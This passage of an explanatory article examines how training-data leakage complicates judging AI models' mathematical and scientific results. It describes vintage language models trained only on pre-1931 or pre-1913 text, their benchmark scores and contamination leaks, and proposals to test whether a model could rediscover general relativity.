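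The dates do not rule out the other explanation. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and was still training it during the effort, when it switched the agents to a newer version. By then, the pair's work was far enough along for rumours to circulate. People may type a solution into a chatbot long before they publish it, so an evaluator who compares only the training cutoff with the publication date would miss this route into the training data. Reading the agents' logs would not show which explanation is right either, for the same reason as with Aletheia.

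Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, and a colleague had earlier spent months discussing a research problem with ChatGPT. When OpenAI produced a proof that concerned him, Thom asked whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could reach them while it worked. Notebookcheck reports that Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom argues that the reply dealt only with direct access, and now calls it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. A company can check its records for access, but showing that one set of conversations had no effect on a model's weights is much harder.

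Even if the pair's drafts entered the training data, they could not have supplied the whole answer. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a force, and neither side says the pair had a complete proof for Navier–Stokes. The model might have learned a method or some intermediate results from the drafts, but its agents would still have had to deal with viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion that produces a singularity.

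## Talkie: a model trained only on text from before 1931

Evaluators usually start with a recent model and look for a problem it hasn't seen, but they can also start with a problem and train a model only on text that predates it. Researchers call such a model a vintage language model, a term from the AI researcher Owain Evans. An unpublished draft from 2026 can end up in the training data of a model being trained that year, but not in training text that ends in 1930. If the developers have filtered the text properly, any problem first posed and solved after the cutoff is new to the model, however many copies are now on the web. An olympiad question from 1965 is then as clean a test as one from last week, which would end the shortage of new problems that makes a cutoff gap so hard to measure in current models.

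In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930-13b, the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published before it. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing.

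The pairs of models in the planting experiments differed only in the texts that researchers had added. Talkie and its twin have different training data throughout, so the gap between their scores reflects everything a model learns from web text, not just leaked test problems.

### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval, the programming test that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite almost completely, to pairs of vintage and modern models of several sizes. Text from before 1931 contains no Python code or descriptions of digital computers, so they put a few randomly chosen Python functions in each prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct. They report the results in a chart without exact scores, on a scale that ends at 25%. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but improved slowly but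 steadily with size.

One success in 100 attempts is a generous standard. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^100

For a *p* of only 1%, this is 63%.

All the correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. If *a* is 0 and *z* is 25, the two rules are

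encoded position = (position + 5) mod 26

decoded position = (position − 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The letter *y* is at 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which leaves 3, so *y* becomes *d*. Decoding *d* gives 3 − 5 = −2, or 24 after wrapping around the alphabet, which is *y* again. Talkie copied the encoding line and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the line has only four arithmetic signs, so a model that copied it with occasional random errors would sometimes change the right one. If that happened in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 87%. The success rate per attempt would be much more informative. If a model made this change half the time and rarely made any other, chance would clearly not explain it.

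Julius Caesar used a similar cipher, and books from before 1931 explain how to reverse it. Talkie can't have memorized the Python solution unless later text leaked into its training data, but it could have learned the method and applied it in an unfamiliar notation, which would not count as reasoning on the strict view.

### How weak talkie is

On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin at basic language understanding and arithmetic, but it did worse on average, especially on knowledge questions. Many of those questions are about things nobody knew in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap.

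Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the subjects that old books cover and from errors in scanning them. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, provide an outside comparison. They trained their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They also tested GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model by the independent researcher Michael Hla, along with OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 2025. Their tests included ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.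 They removed modern topics from HellaSwag, then had Claude rewrite some of the remaining questions in the style of around 1800, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Random guessing would give a score of about 25% on all of these.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag without modern topics | HellaSwag in old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 35.6% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
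| TypewriterLM | 27.9% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 28.2% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Talkie is only slightly ahead of GPT-2 XL on the modern wording of HellaSwag, although it has eight times as many parameters. With the old wording, Qwen's lead over talkie fell from 15 points to less than 2. A change in difficulty alone can't explain this, because the modern models did worse on the old wording while two of the vintage models did better. Some of a modern model's advantage on a modern test evidently comes from familiarity with the prose, rather than from recall of the test or better reasoning.

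A modern model can know more about the past than a vintage one. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6% on free-response knowledge questions, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.2%. Talkie was much better at sounding like the period. The apparent date of its writing was off by an average of 12.6 years, compared with 84.2 for Qwen.

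### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues' own report contains counterexamples to their description of vintage models as free of contamination "by construction". An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of a Nature feature, adds that the 1930 model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s.

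Text from after 1930 can enter the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue, or through an introduction or footnote that an editor added to an old book. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that judged each document by its short word sequences, but some later material got past it. They also found that better transcription software, which uses modern AI to read scanned pages, sometimes inserted modern facts.

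Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes. Both came from long-running series catalogued under the date of their first volume, so the later volumes got through a filter set to 1913. The researchers could trace the leaks because they had the training text. Levine and colleagues released talkie's weights but not, at launch, its training text (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*), which makes it harder for outsiders to trace leaks in the same way.

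One way to look for leakage is a measure similar to perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events:

surprise per byte = −log₂(*P*) / number of bytes

Here *P* is the probability the model gives the description, and a byte is roughly one letter. A 50-letter description with a probability of 1 in 2^60 scores 1.2. On nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, talkie's average surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is good evidence that most later text is missing from the training data, but it doesn't rule out a few leaked books, which would hardly change an average over hundreds of events.

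Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about events from 1700 to 2025. An answer had to include correct information that was not in the question.

| Version of talkie | Events up to the cutoff | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8% of 719 | 0.3% of 1,025 |
| After post-training | 53.3% of 719 | 0.9% of 1,025 |

The 0.9% is about nine events, and talkie didn't give the right year for any of them. But it could explain only about half of the earlier events, so the test would probably miss many leaks too. If talkie could explain leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 1.7% of the later events would be in its training text (0.9 divided by 53.3). The real share could be higher, because an event mentioned in a stray footnote is harder for a model to learn than a war described in thousands of books. Results for famous events are also a poor guide to whether a particular theorem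 or patent leaked.

Post-training is another possible source of later knowledge. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of its replies, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits, and at one stage the smaller version answered like a web listicle.

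The table shows no clear sign that talkie also learned about later events from Claude. Correct answers about them rose from roughly three to nine, but correct answers about earlier events rose sixfold, so talkie may just have become better at giving answers it had already learned. Evaluators can avoid the question by testing the base model. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, building its training answers almost entirely from words in a historical source passage, though Claude wrote some of the questions.

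### The general relativity test

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Talkie can't be used for this test because its training text covers the years when the theory became famous. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for xerography, the process photocopiers use, but they report no attempts.

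Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, comes closest to a real attempt. 张 describes how Hla gave a model trained on pre-1900 text the observations behind quantum physics and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a passenger can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model once generated the claim that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's idea that light comes in separate quanta. Usually it failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

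Even the good answer may come largely from the old texts. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and in the 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses. The answer may also draw on later text, since Hla's notes for a stricter version of the model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, state that the standard version's training text includes some material from after 1900.

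The experimenter's choice of questions can also give away part of the answer. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how Hla used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-1900 to reason about observations that contradict the physics it had learned, including the photoelectric effect. A physicist in 1900 faced many odd results and didn't know which would overturn the theory. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of rediscovery that avoids some of this help. The AI system would request experiments, and people would supply results only for those that were possible at the time.

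A discovery rarely has a single date. Einstein published the principle behind the elevator thought experiment in 1907, so a model trained only on text up to 1911 could have learned it from his papers. It would still have to find the mathematics that turns the principle into general relativity, which took Einstein until 1915.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that starting from such a principle makes an enormous difference. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions. Too little data existed in Einstein's time to reveal them as a statistical pattern, and nobody could have deduced them from anything else because they were starting points. Zahavy thinks models lack a mechanism for this kind of leap.

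The scarcity of data is a good reason to expect the test to be hard, but it doesn't establish that a language model can't form a new hypothesis. That is a claim about what these models can learn, so it needs evidence from models. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came four months after Zahavy's paper. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards the disproof as a real conceptual advance with some new, small-scale abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The disproof makes a sharp limit on models' ability to form new hypotheses less plausible, but a new idea inside an established field is a smaller step than a new theory of gravity.

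Hla's results add little to this argument. In Luo and colleagues' tests, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge and answered only 36.7% of an easier set of school science questions correctly. Nobody should have expected it to discover relativity, even if language models can make such leaps.

### What a weak, clean model can show

If talkie solves a new kind of problem, that kind can be solved without recalling a published solution, and it becomes more believable that a much stronger model also solved it by reasoning. So far this applies only to tasks such as changing a sign in a short program, which few people would have doubted. If talkie fails, the cause may be its size, its badly transcribed training text or its lack of later ideas, so the failure is almost no evidence about a modern model. Talkie's score also doesn't show how much of a modern model's score comes from recall,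 because a strong model may recall a solution that it could also have worked out.

Surprising successes need particular care, because a small leak matters more when the model is weak. Suppose an evaluator gives talkie a 1% chance of being able to derive a certain later discovery, and a 1% chance of reproducing it from a leaked document if it can't. By the same calculation as before, a correct answer raises the chance that talkie has the ability to only

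0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 50%

If the chance had started at 30%, as before, it would have risen to 98%. So an evaluator who saw talkie describe a Turing machine would have to search its training text for Turing before concluding anything.

Larger vintage models would make both successes and failures more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the summer of 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That is far less text than Meta used for Llama 3, and the amount of writing from before 1931 is fixed.

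A later cutoff allows more training text but leaves fewer problems that are new to the model. Luo and colleagues cite families of models for financial research with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A team of economic historians built another family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Such families allow a comparison that talkie and its twin do not. If the 1913 and 1946 models both solved a problem whose solution first appeared in 1936, the later model's access to that solution would not explain its success well. If only the 1946 model solved it, that model might have recalled the solution or benefited from 33 more years of science.
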